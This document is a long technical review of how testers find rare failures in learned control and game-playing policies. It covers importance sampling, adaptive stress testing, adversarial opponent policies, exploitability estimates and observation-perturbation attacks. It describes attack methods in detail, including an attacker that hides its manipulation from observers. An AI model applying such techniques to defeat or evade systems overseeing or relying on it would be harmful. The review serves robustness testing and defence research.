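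As an alternative, Reichherzer and colleagues used the sampled failures to estimate how steeply the failure rate falls as the model moves back towards its safe version, then extrapolated. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. But the extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes at a steady pace, and in one task with little overlap the estimate was too low by a factor of about eight.

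Uesato and colleagues also checked their estimates against direct counts from 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. Their estimates would have varied widely if the predictor had badly undersampled some kind of failure. A tester who needs importance sampling because direct counting takes too many episodes can't make this check. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running an ordinary random test and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This protects against a predictor that misses common failures but not one that misses rare ones.

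### Failures that take several steps

In these experiments, the tester chose only how an episode began. Danger on the road or in the air often depends on a sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most probable sequence that ends in failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

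The searcher controls chance events in a simulator, such as the manoeuvres that pilots make before they receive an instruction. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose. At the end, it receives a bonus if the aircraft nearly collided, or a penalty equal to the distance by which they missed each other. Adding the logarithms of probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so among sequences that end in a near-collision, the most probable one has the highest total reward. For example, three events with a probability of 1 in 10 each (1 in 1,000 together) receive a higher reward than two with a probability of 1 in 100 each (1 in 10,000 together).

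Lee and colleagues ran the search on 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot took to respond, so the pilot was below the other aircraft when starting to climb. ACAS X reversed its instruction too late. The search found no near-collisions in the other 82 encounters, but some may still have been possible.

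*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars and found that deep reinforcement learning located failures that were more probable than those found by the original tree search, and did so more efficiently. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) note that the reward for probable events may lead the searcher to choose only those events and never reach a failure. A measure of how close the system came to failing helps, but testers can't always devise one. They instead used Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for tasks where rewards give little guidance, and found failures in a simulated pedestrian crossing that other reinforcement-learning methods had missed.

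Adaptive stress testing does not estimate how often failures occur. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined a search over sequences with importance weights to estimate the crash rate of a self-driving car. They trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at chosen moments and otherwise to drive as people do in recorded traffic. The weight of an episode is the product of the weights of all its steps:

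w = [P(u₁ | s₁)/Q(u₁ | s₁)] × [P(u₂ | s₂)/Q(u₂ | s₂)] × …

where u is what the surrounding cars do in traffic situation s, P is its probability in ordinary traffic and Q its probability in the test.

Suppose a neighbouring car has a 0.1% chance of cutting in at a given moment, and the test raises this to 10%. The episode's weight is then divided by 100 if the car cuts in, and multiplied by 0.999/0.9, or 1.11, if it doesn't. After 100 such moments without a cut-in, the weight would be about 34,000, and a crash in that episode would dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore altered behaviour only at critical moments, when a crash was possible within about a second. They also trained the surrounding cars only on data from those moments, which in one setting meant discarding 99.8% of steps.

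In that setting, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 1 in 6 million episodes with ordinary simulated traffic and 1 in 300 with adversarial traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates matched. Estimating the crash rate to the same precision took 190 million ordinary tests but about 91,000 adversarial ones.

A higher crash count can be misleading, because a test that causes many crashes of one kind can still undersample others. In one variant of the training method, the surrounding cars learned only from their own latest behaviour. They caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the weighted estimate came out too low.

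Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary testing would need more than 20 million on each. Nobody could run that many track tests to check the results, so confidence in them depends mainly on the agreement found in simulation. The crash rates also apply only to the modelled conditions, in which the researchers varied the roads and the behaviour of other vehicles but not, for example, the weather.

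### Legal moves that defeat chess models

The same kind of search can test whether a model has learned the rules of its environment. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks to continue written records of chess games. Some networks learned only from the lists of moves, while the others also received the legal moves at each point, the positions of the pieces, or both. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the three largest collections of games proposed a legal move at least 99.75% of the time.

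The researchers then had an attacker play White against each model. The attacker made only legal moves and succeeded if the model ever replied with an illegal one. For each legal move available, the strongest attacker calculated the probability that the model would give to its most likely illegal reply, then played the move that made this probability highest. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 97% of games, while an attacker that played at random succeeded in 67%. An attacker that played the legal moves the model considered least likely succeeded in only 52%.

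These figures aren't directly comparable with the 99.75%, which is measured per move. A model with a 0.25% error rate on each move would make at least one illegal move in about 17% of games with 75 replies. The random player's results are a better baseline, and the strongest attacker did better than random play against every model.

A model trained on 16 million games between people at first seemed much more reliable, but Balogh and Jelasity had begun each game with ten moves from its training data. When they began with random legal moves instead, the model made illegal moves much more often.

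| Opening | Random player succeeds | Strongest attacker succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 moves from training games | 11% | under 40% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

Such positions rarely arise in play between people, so the model had little training on them, although the same rules apply. The attacker needed to read the model's move probabilities but needed no special access to the board.

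### Failure rates, worst cases and causes

A search for failures can produce an estimate of how often a policy fails, a lower bound on its vulnerability, or a diagnosis of why it fails. The first two can differ by a factor of thousands. The agent in the original worked example fails once in 100,000 episodes of ordinary use, but an attacker who chooses how each episode starts can make it fail at least 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes when started from random poses, and about once in 33 when started from poses chosen with the predictor.

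Estimating how often a system fails requires a realistic model of ordinary use, a record of how likely the test was to sample each case, and a reasonable chance of sampling every important kind of failure. Lee and colleagues found 18 near-collisions in 100 searches, but this is not an estimate of how often they occur, because the search chose the most dangerous manoeuvres it could find in encounters already likely to end badly. Estimates of how often ACAS X fails came from ordinary simulation. In one set of 75 million encounters, it allowed a near-collision in 3.6 of every 10,000, compared with 4.4 for the older system it replaced.

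A lower bound requires only one repeatable failure that the threat model allows. Searches usually cover only a limited part of the failure space (*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, 2026), so the bound can be very loose. For example, the two chess attackers succeeded in 52% and 97% of games against the same model.

To find the cause of a failure, the tester has to compare cases that differ in one respect. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators with the same random seeds, one with ACAS X and one with the older system, and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. This excludes encounters that neither system could have handled. In the chess study, many models suddenly became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Since the rules don't change at move 150, the models must have learned something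 tied to the length of the game record. Failures found by search can suggest such causes, but they don't show how common each one is in ordinary use, because the search is biased toward some kinds of failure.

### Training on the failures that a search finds

Developers want to fix the failures that a search finds. Suppose a driving agent fails on 100 equally likely tracks, a search finds ten of them, and the developers train the agent until it passes all ten. It may have learned to take sharp corners more slowly, which would also help on the other 90, or it may have learned only those ten tracks. It passes the ten either way, but in the second case its failure rate has fallen by only a tenth.

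Uesato and colleagues saw something similar when they retested agents from starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often revealed failures much faster than random testing. But one humanoid agent passed all of these tests and still fell from other starting poses. Training the driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test had cut their failure rate about twentyfold. Fewer than 20 of the tracks they had failed in training could occur in the test, and none of those caused another failure, though random testing still revealed failures on other tracks.

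Importance sampling with new episodes remains unbiased after such training, but it may become much less useful. In the example with two kinds of hazardous start, suppose the developers eliminate every failure the predictor can identify. Failures of the second kind remain, at a rate of 1 in 100,000. If the tester uses the old predictor again, a test of 1,000 new episodes will show no failures 199 times out of 200. The tester therefore needs new episodes and also a new predictor, which should if possible be trained on weaker agents that fail in the ways that remain.

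A held-out attacker, one not used in training, can show whether a repair works beyond the attacks used to make it. Researchers tested the Go program KataGo this way, training new attackers after its developers had retrained it. If the held-out attacker searches the same way as the training attacker, as the new adversaries did in Pinto and colleagues' robot tests, it may miss the same failures. Like RobustBench's fixed attacks, it also becomes less informative if developers repeatedly choose the version of the agent that does best against it.

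It may still make sense to use one search for both training and testing. Rare failures take a lot of effort to find, and the records needed to train a failure predictor already exist. The predictor can show developers where to collect more training data and testers where to look for remaining failures. Training and testing need separate episodes, and the test should include kinds of failure that the developers did not train on. If the tester only divides the failures at random, near-copies of the training cases will end up in the test.

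He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used one risk predictor to choose training data for robot policies and, in some tasks, to decide during use whether a specially trained policy should take over from the original. In two simulated manipulation tasks, 12 rounds of training on data chosen this way reduced the average failure rate to 2.34%, compared with 3.36% for randomly chosen data. The researchers counted failures directly in 25,000 episodes per task. The specially trained policy acted throughout, so the improvement came from training, not from switching between policies.

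In other tasks, training on risky cases made ordinary performance worse. On one set of simulated manipulation tasks, the policy trained on risky cases failed 2.13% of the time and the original 1.87%. Switching between the two lowered the failure rate to 1.40%. The researchers chose the threshold for switching on separate validation episodes, which is fairer than choosing it on the test data. But for the two tasks with repeated training, they reported the best result from several rounds of testing, which they acknowledge may be optimistic.

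Their test on a real robot arm, which had to pick up a banana and put it down, used importance weights. The estimated failure rate was 3.72% with the predictor's training data and 8.53% with random data, with the same switching rule in both cases. Some of the 50 trials had much larger weights than others, so together the trials carried only as much information as about 12 equally weighted ones. In a sample of 12, one failure more or less changes the estimate by about eight percentage points, so the test can't show that the predictor's training data made this robot more reliable.

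## Opponents trained to make one agent fail, since 2019

An attacker can also learn by trial and error while playing against the policy under test. In May 2019, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents this way and called them adversarial policies. An adversarial policy makes one fixed victim fail, using only legal actions in a shared environment.

In the two-player form of a Markov decision process, known as a Markov game, the next state depends on both players' actions. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability of reaching state s′ when the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action b. The victim is frozen, so it chooses b with a fixed probability π(b | s). The attacker therefore faces a one-player problem with transition probabilities

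T_attacker(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s)·T(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the victim's possible actions. The same substitution gives the attacker's expected reward. This is the same one-player problem that defines a best response. The attacker never computes the sum. It learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from many games against the victim.

### Simulated humanoid games

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that Bansal and colleagues had released in 2018 for games between two simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, a player wins by staying on its feet after its opponent falls. Each robot observes the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The attacked policies had trained in pairs by self-play,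 against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps.

The attackers trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many as their victims. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. They received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. The researchers trained five attackers against each victim and reported the results of the best one over 1,000 games.

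In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86% of games as the blocker, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It lay contorted on the ground, never standing up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker in Kick and Defend never stood up either. In Sumo Humans, a player that falls loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won.

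### Controls for strangeness and obstruction

Gleave and colleagues tested whether almost any strange opponent might confuse a policy that had faced only competent ones. They used one opponent that moved at random and one that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, so strangeness alone rarely defeated the victims there. In Kick and Defend, these opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so the trained attacker's success in that game is weaker evidence of a specially adapted strategy.

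The attacker might also have won by getting in the runner's way. To check, the researchers blinded the runner to the attacker's movements by replacing the attacker's joint positions in the runner's observations with a typical opponent's starting positions. The table gives the share of games that the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner is blinded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
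| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but won 99% of games against the attacker. The attacker's body was still in the same place, so its effect on the runner came almost entirely through what the runner observed. An ideal decision maker never loses by receiving extra information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help, but the runner had not learned to ignore a blocker lying on the ground.

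### The number of inputs an attacker controls

Research on image classifiers suggested that a policy might be easier to attack if the attacker controls more of its inputs. Gleave and colleagues compared Sumo Humans, where the opponent's position takes 24 numbers to describe, with the same game between four-legged robots called Ants, where it takes 15. The attackers won far less often in the Ants version. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two bodies also move differently and a four-legged robot may be harder to topple.

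In one small game, giving the opponent control of extra inputs was enough to make a policy vulnerable. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) used Simple Push, in which only one player, the defender, knows which of two landmarks is the real target. The same attack method at first found no successful adversarial policy. The researchers then let each player send its opponent a symbol from a fixed set at every step. The symbols had no effect on movement or reward, and the best policy would ignore them. The attack succeeded with 50 or more symbols and failed with fewer than 25.

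Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations in each victim's network during games against a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model to them to estimate how likely any new pattern was. The attackers caused the least likely patterns in the victims' networks. A random opponent caused patterns that were only slightly more likely, but it hardly ever won at sumo or You Shall Not Pass, so unusual activations can't fully explain why the victims lost to the attackers.

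### Retraining the victim

Gleave and colleagues tried to fix the runner's weakness by training it against its attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%. But the retrained runner no longer played well against the normal blocker. A second version, trained against the attacker in some episodes and the normal blocker in others, did better, although the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, about ten percentage points more than before retraining.

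The researchers then froze both repaired runners and trained a new attacker against each. The new attackers won at least as often as the original had won against the original runner. They also beat the original runner, so retraining had not replaced the old weakness with an unrelated one. The new attackers lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the original had made it fall without contact. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that the repair had protected the runner against confusion and that more rounds might help. *Defending against Adversarial Policies*, a forum post on the same game, describes several further rounds, which produced attackers with new tricks, including one that dropped quickly onto its back and one that did the splits.

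### Approximate best response

In April 2020, Timbers and colleagues published approximate best response, a method that also trains an opponent against one fixed agent, but to estimate the agent's exploitability. The opponent plans ahead and can query the agent's policy as it plans, which gives it more access than the attackers had in the earlier humanoid experiments.

Before each move in a card game, the program calculates the probability of each possible hidden hand, as local best response does. It draws a hand from these probabilities and simulates the game from there, using a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate who will win from positions it has no time to play out. It repeats this hundreds of times, drawing a new hand each time and concentrating on the moves that have done best so far. The more simulations went through a move, the more likely the program is to play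 it. The network then learns to predict these choices and the final result, which improves its suggestions in the next games.

Timbers and colleagues checked the method on Leduc poker, which uses six cards, and the bluffing game Liar's Dice, both small enough for exact calculation. They tested a policy that plays at random and one trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives exploitability summed over both seats.

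| Game and policy | Exact value | Approximate best response | Share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liar's Dice, random | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice, A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Leduc poker, random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc poker, A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |

The trained policies were slightly more exploitable than random play. Ordinary matches would not have revealed how weak they were. A nearly optimal opponent won only about 30% of what the best response could have won from the A2C policy in Leduc poker, because an optimal player protects itself rather than looking for its opponent's mistakes.

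The method can also miss a large weakness in a simple policy. In a larger form of poker, it found 69% of the exploitability of a policy that always calls, while local best response, whose hand-written estimate assumes an opponent that always calls, found 99%. Training is also slow. In Leduc poker, the approximate best response took 150 seconds, while an exact one takes about 30 millionths of a second.

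### An exploit in Go and none in chess

For larger games, Timbers and colleagues trained their own versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by self-play and combines a neural network with a search of future moves. Even without search, their Go network won every game against two established Go programs. An opponent trained with approximate best response still learned to beat it reliably.

The exploit depended on how the computer scored the game. In Go, play ends when both players pass. People then agree on which stones are dead (unable to avoid capture) and remove them before counting. Most computer versions skip this step and count every stone left on the board. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full, and when both players passed, the dead stones still on the board gave it the win. AlphaZero had predicted a certain win for itself. Timbers and colleagues suspect that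 it had seen such boards only at the very beginning of self-play and had since forgotten that passing on them loses.

The exploit shows that AlphaZero failed at the version of Go it was playing, after beating strong opponents at it. It does not show that AlphaZero was weak at Go as people play it, because AlphaZero would have won these games under human scoring. The same dispute about scoring arose over the later attacks on KataGo.

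In chess, approximate best response found an exploit in a version of the agent saved after 50,000 training updates, but none in versions saved after 100,000 or more. The agent was not especially strong. With search, it could beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, at level 5 but not at any higher level, so there were almost certainly better opponents than the one approximate best response trained.

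Timbers and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of wins to learn from. Suppose an untrained attacker wins one game in a million. In 100,000 games, it has only about a 10% chance of winning at all. Without a win, it has almost no information about which of its moves were good, so it may never improve even if a reliable way to win exists. The victim's score would then look the same as a robust victim's. The researchers suggest first training the attacker's network on games between copies of the victim, so that it at least begins as a competent player.

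### Effort as a measure

The effort needed to find an exploit may still provide information about an agent that its exploitability does not. An opponent would quickly learn to beat an agent that always resigns, but might need a long time to find a single obscure losing line. Timbers and colleagues found that the Go program took significantly longer to exploit when it could search more moves ahead, although the attacker succeeded at every setting they tried.

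The number of training steps an attacker needs depends on its algorithm, its starting point and its access to the victim, as well as on the victim itself, so it is most useful for comparing victims under the same attack. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Beyond Reasoning*, giving each attacker one million steps to train against a saved version of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In the three-player game, attackers won about 1.0 units per round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones. Attackers with larger networks did not win more. These results support the claim that Solly improved, but Dewey and colleagues still describe the 0.25 as a lower bound on what an attacker could win.

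Similar tests have become common in research on game-playing algorithms. *NashPG* (2025) trains a new attacker for 10,000 updates against each saved version of a policy when exact calculation is infeasible. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) provides exact calculations, each taking roughly 30 to 90 seconds, for five games with millions of distinct situations. Researchers can use them to check trained attackers against the true worst case in games larger than Leduc poker. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exact best responses to judge algorithms written by language models, because a test against fixed opponents can favour an agent that exploits those opponents' quirks but is itself easy to exploit.

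### An older weakness in self-play

Gleave and colleagues called their finding a "previously unrecognized problem" in deep reinforcement learning. Poker researchers already knew of the general problem. By 2011, they had used exact best-response calculations to find large weaknesses in leading poker programs.

Researchers also knew that agents can overfit to the partners they train with. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random starting point. They then mixed players from different pairs. In one version of laser tag, where agents score by hitting each other with a beam of light, the average combined score was 30.44 for agents that had trained together and 20.03 for agents that had not, a drop of 34.2%. On a map where the agents could see less of each other's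 surroundings, the drop was 71.7%. Scores hardly changed in two other games, where the agents did not need to coordinate.

The unfamiliar partners in this test were not adversarial. Gleave and colleagues argue that their result is different because their victims could beat a range of opponents and so did not depend on particular partners. That argument is weaker for You Shall Not Pass than for sumo and Kick and Defend, because Bansal and colleagues had released only one trained pair for that game.

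Gleave and colleagues argue that their adversarial policies' success is surprising, even though the policies were trained to beat their victims, because self-play was expected to make the victims robust. In a zero-sum game, self-play already trains each player against an opponent rewarded for beating it, much as in adversarial training. Theory did not guarantee that this would work, but self-play had produced agents that beat leading human players at Go and other games, so it was reasonable to wonder whether the theoretical gaps mattered in practice.

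If the runner and the normal blocker had been playing optimally against each other, no other blocker could have won more than 47% of games against that runner, but one won 86%. The 39-point difference is a lower bound on the combined exploitability of the runner and the normal blocker. It doesn't show how much of the weakness belongs to each, because nobody knows how often an optimal blocker would beat an optimal runner.

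Exploitability was known before these experiments, which showed that it can be severe in neural-network policies with continuous movement, and that an attacker with no access to the network can find it with little compute. They also showed that the winning strategy may be useless against almost any other opponent, including the same victim when it cannot see the attacker.

### Training against a population

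Rock-paper-scissors shows why repeated retraining can fail. A victim that always plays rock loses to an attacker that plays paper. Retrained against paper, the victim switches to scissors and loses to a new attacker that plays rock. The next retraining moves the victim to paper, the one after that returns it to rock, and each new attacker still wins. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternately retraining the victim and the attacker can fail to converge even in simple zero-sum games.

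One remedy is to remember earlier opponents. In policy-space response oracles, a method from Lanctot and colleagues, each player keeps a growing list of policies. The program plays every combination, records the results in a table and calculates how often each player should use each policy on its list. It then trains a new policy for each player as an approximate best response to the other's mixture, adds it to the list and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, once all three moves are on the list, an equilibrium calculation gives each a probability of one third, and no new attacker can gain anything. A faster version cut the loss with unfamiliar partners from 34.2% to 5.5% on the first laser-tag map and from 71.7% to 15.0% on the other.

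In the worst case, the list of strategies must grow until it contains every possible one, which is impossible in a large game. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, trained agents for a seven-player board game in which a turn can have more than 10²¹ combinations of legal moves. Their program samples a few moves and a few replies from the other players, picks the move with the best average result and trains the agent to imitate it. This reduced the agents' measured exploitability, but the researchers report that the agents remained "fairly exploitable".

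Czempin and Gleave tested a simpler defence against newly trained attackers. They trained one agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. The agent and each opponent trained for 25 million timesteps, so a population of n opponents required n + 1 times 25 million timesteps in total. The researchers then froze the agent and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million timesteps.

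In a zero-sum version of laser tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million timesteps on average to start beating agents trained by ordinary self-play. They needed almost twice as many against an agent trained with a population of 80 opponents, a modest gain for a defence that required about 80 times as much training. With longer training, however, attackers did better against the population-trained agents. They eventually beat these agents on average, while their results against self-play agents got worse after about 20 million timesteps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker against self-play agents is less stable. If so, the later scores reflect the attackers' learning problems more than the strength of the self-play agents.

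In Simple Push with the added symbols, two opponents were enough, and larger populations brought no clear benefit. The new attackers had to train for at least as many timesteps as the victim had to outperform its normal opponents. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the population size needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and Simple Push allows only a few. They used only one attack method, so a different one might still defeat these agents easily.

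### Defences with proofs

A proof could cover attackers that nobody has trained. In a zero-sum game, two policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing its own policy. If V(π, δ) is the victim's expected return against attacker δ, and π* and δ* are an equilibrium pair, then

V(π*, δ*) ≤ V(π*, δ) for every attacker δ

because δ* is already the attacker's best choice against π*. The victim can therefore count on at least V(π*, δ*) whatever the attacker does. Guo and colleagues built their training method, PATROL, on this fact and proved that it converges to an equilibrium as training continues without end. They report that its policies withstood existing attacks better than those trained by self-play in games that included simulated robots and the video game StarCraft II.

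But the guarantee applies only to the equilibrium, and any real training run stops before reaching it. Without a bound on the finished policy's distance from equilibrium, the proof does not bound that policy's worst case, so testers still have to train attackers against the policy.

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) proved in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* that their training method brings the victim's average exploitability over the run within any chosen distance δ of the lowest possible value in a finite number of steps. The attacker and victim learn at the same time, but the attacker takes much larger steps. It therefore stays close to a best response, and each small change to the victim improves the victim's result against an opponent close to its worst. With equal step sizes, their policies can cycle. In the proof, the step sizes are proportional to δ⁸ for the victim and δ⁴ for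 the attacker. With δ = 0.1 and constants left out, these are 0.00000001 and 0.0001.

The theorem requires starting states that give the learner a reasonable chance of exploring the states that matter. It also assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for every action in every state, which excludes neural networks, so Liu and colleagues tested those by experiment. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, they could calculate exploitability exactly, and training with a faster attacker reduced it more than training with equal speeds. In a simulated sumo game, they trained a new attacker against each finished victim. Attackers won less often against victims trained with their method than against those trained with self-play or two other methods. This is good evidence of an improvement, but not a guarantee for the sumo policies.

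### Stronger and less conspicuous attackers

Liu and colleagues also considered an attacker that only partly controls the other player, as when someone hijacks a machine that sometimes resists. At each step the attacker's policy acts with probability ε, and the player's normal policy acts otherwise. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the victim's expected return can change by at most

2ε/(1 − γ)²

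For γ = 0.99, the greatest possible return is 100, and the formula gives 100 when ε = 0.005. The bound is therefore uninformative once the attacker controls more than one step in 200. In the sumo experiments, an attacker with partial control could win as often as one with full control while making the game look much more normal, so someone watching for robots that lie on the ground might miss the attack.

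Other researchers gave the attacker more guidance than a win or a loss at the end of each game. Guo and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Wu and colleagues that also rewards the attacker for changing the victim's actions. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* changes the attacker's objective too, and reports that the resulting attackers can exploit unfairness in the game itself. Such a win may not reveal a flaw in the victim, because even an optimal player may lose most games when playing the disadvantaged side. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2023) added a component that learns to imitate the victim, and reported better results than earlier methods in four simulated robot games.

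Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model, GPT-4o, to write the attacker's reward function. In each of four rounds, the model proposed four functions and the researchers trained an attacker with each. They gave the model the results of the best one before the next round. The attackers then trained further on moments when a wrong action by the victim would do the most harm. The table gives the attackers' success rates in the humanoid games.

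| Game | Method of Gleave and colleagues | 2021 method with changed objective | Method of Jiang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 91% |

The new method did best in every game. But Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% in You Shall Not Pass for the method that scored 51% here. Jiang and colleagues may have used different victims, training lengths or ways of choosing which attacker to report, so it isn't clear from the table how much of the new method's lead comes from its reward functions.

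They also report success rates of 54% to 60% in three simulated motorway tasks, compared with 27% to 33% for the method of Gleave and colleagues. These results are harder to interpret because driving isn't zero-sum. Czempin and Gleave describe a fairer test by Kuutti and colleagues in 2021, which limited the attacking cars to collisions that the victim could have prevented. Policies trained to imitate other drivers were still vulnerable.

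In some attacks on cooperative teams, the attacker takes over one member and the others then fail at their task. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the team may fail only because it has lost a member. In its experiments, making one member act at random could by itself sharply raise the failure rate. Experiments on team attacks therefore need a randomly acting member as a control, just as the humanoid experiments needed random and motionless opponents.

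## Trained observation attackers and the reliability of robustness scores, 2020 to 2026

An attacker who alters what a policy observes can also learn by trial and error. Most observation attacks in 2017 chose each perturbation for its effect on the next action, so they could miss the damage a planned sequence would do. From 2020, researchers trained attackers to lower the return over the whole episode, and some policies that had withstood earlier attacks failed badly against these attackers.

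Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. This model extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set B(s) for each state s, which contains the observations that the attacker may show the policy when the true state is s. If a car's position sensor can be wrong by up to two metres, B(s) contains every position within two metres of the true one. The attacker ν picks one of these observations, ν(s), and the policy chooses its action with probability π(a | ν(s)). The environment then transitions from the true state s.

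The observation-attack model differs from a robust Markov decision process, in which the adversary changes the dynamics and the policy sees the true state. It also differs from ordinary sensor noise, which has fixed probabilities, because the attacker can choose the most harmful error every time.

### The best attack on a fixed policy

As with a best response in a game, the frozen victim is part of the attacker's environment, so finding the best attacker is an ordinary decision problem. The attacker's states are the true states, its possible actions in state s are the observations in B(s), and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The victim's worst-case value then satisfies

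V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ)·T(s′ | s, a)·[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over actions a and next states s′. To solve the equation, a program starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state and uses the results as its next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the exact worst case. With γ = 0.99, about 460 passes reduce the error to a hundredth of its original size. A best attacker always exists, and it needs neither memory nor randomness.

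### No defence that is best from every state

The designer's side of the problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example that works like three rooms in a circle. In each room the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns 1 for leaving room 1 or for staying in room 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The attacker can make it observe any of the three rooms. The table gives the return under the worst attack, with γ = 0.99.

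| Policy | Starts in room 1 | Starts in room 2 | Starts in room 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave room 1, stay in the others | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attacker, the policy in the top row earns 100 from every room. The attacker defeats it by showing room 2 when the agent is in room 1, and room 1 when the agent is anywhere else. A policy that tosses a coin ignores the observation, so the attacker can't affect it.

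Only a policy that always stays can guarantee 100 from rooms 2 and 3. If a policy sometimes moved on after seeing a particular room, the attacker would show it that room. But always staying earns nothing from room 1, where a coin toss earns 50. So no policy that depends only on the current observation is best from every room. A designer who knows how often episodes start in each room can choose a compromise. If all three are equally likely, always staying averages 66.7 and tossing a coin averages 50.

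An agent under attack can sometimes do better by remembering earlier observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, studied an agent that had to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding traps. It used a table of the best action for each square instead of a neural network. An attacker that could shift the agent's observed position by one square repeatedly made it walk into a trap. A policy with memory, computed against this same attacker, scored almost as well as if there had been no attack. A new attacker trained against the policy with memory might still have beaten it.

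Neural networks therefore can't be the whole cause of the weakness. The table contained no errors, but a move that is right for one square can be disastrous on the square beside it.

### SA-RL and PA-AD

The exact calculation requires a list of all states, which can't be made for a walking robot, so in 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, a method now known as SA-RL. At each step, the attacker's network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the program trims to the permitted size and adds to the observation. The victim then acts, and the attacker receives the negative of the victim's reward. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's weights, but it must train against the victim in the victim's environment.

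The researchers compared SA-RL with earlier attacks on policies trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. One earlier attack changes the victim's next action as much as possible. Another, robust Sarsa, learns to estimate the return from each action, then searches for a perturbation that leads to an action with a low estimate. The table gives the victims' average returns in four simulated walking and running tasks.

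| Task | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
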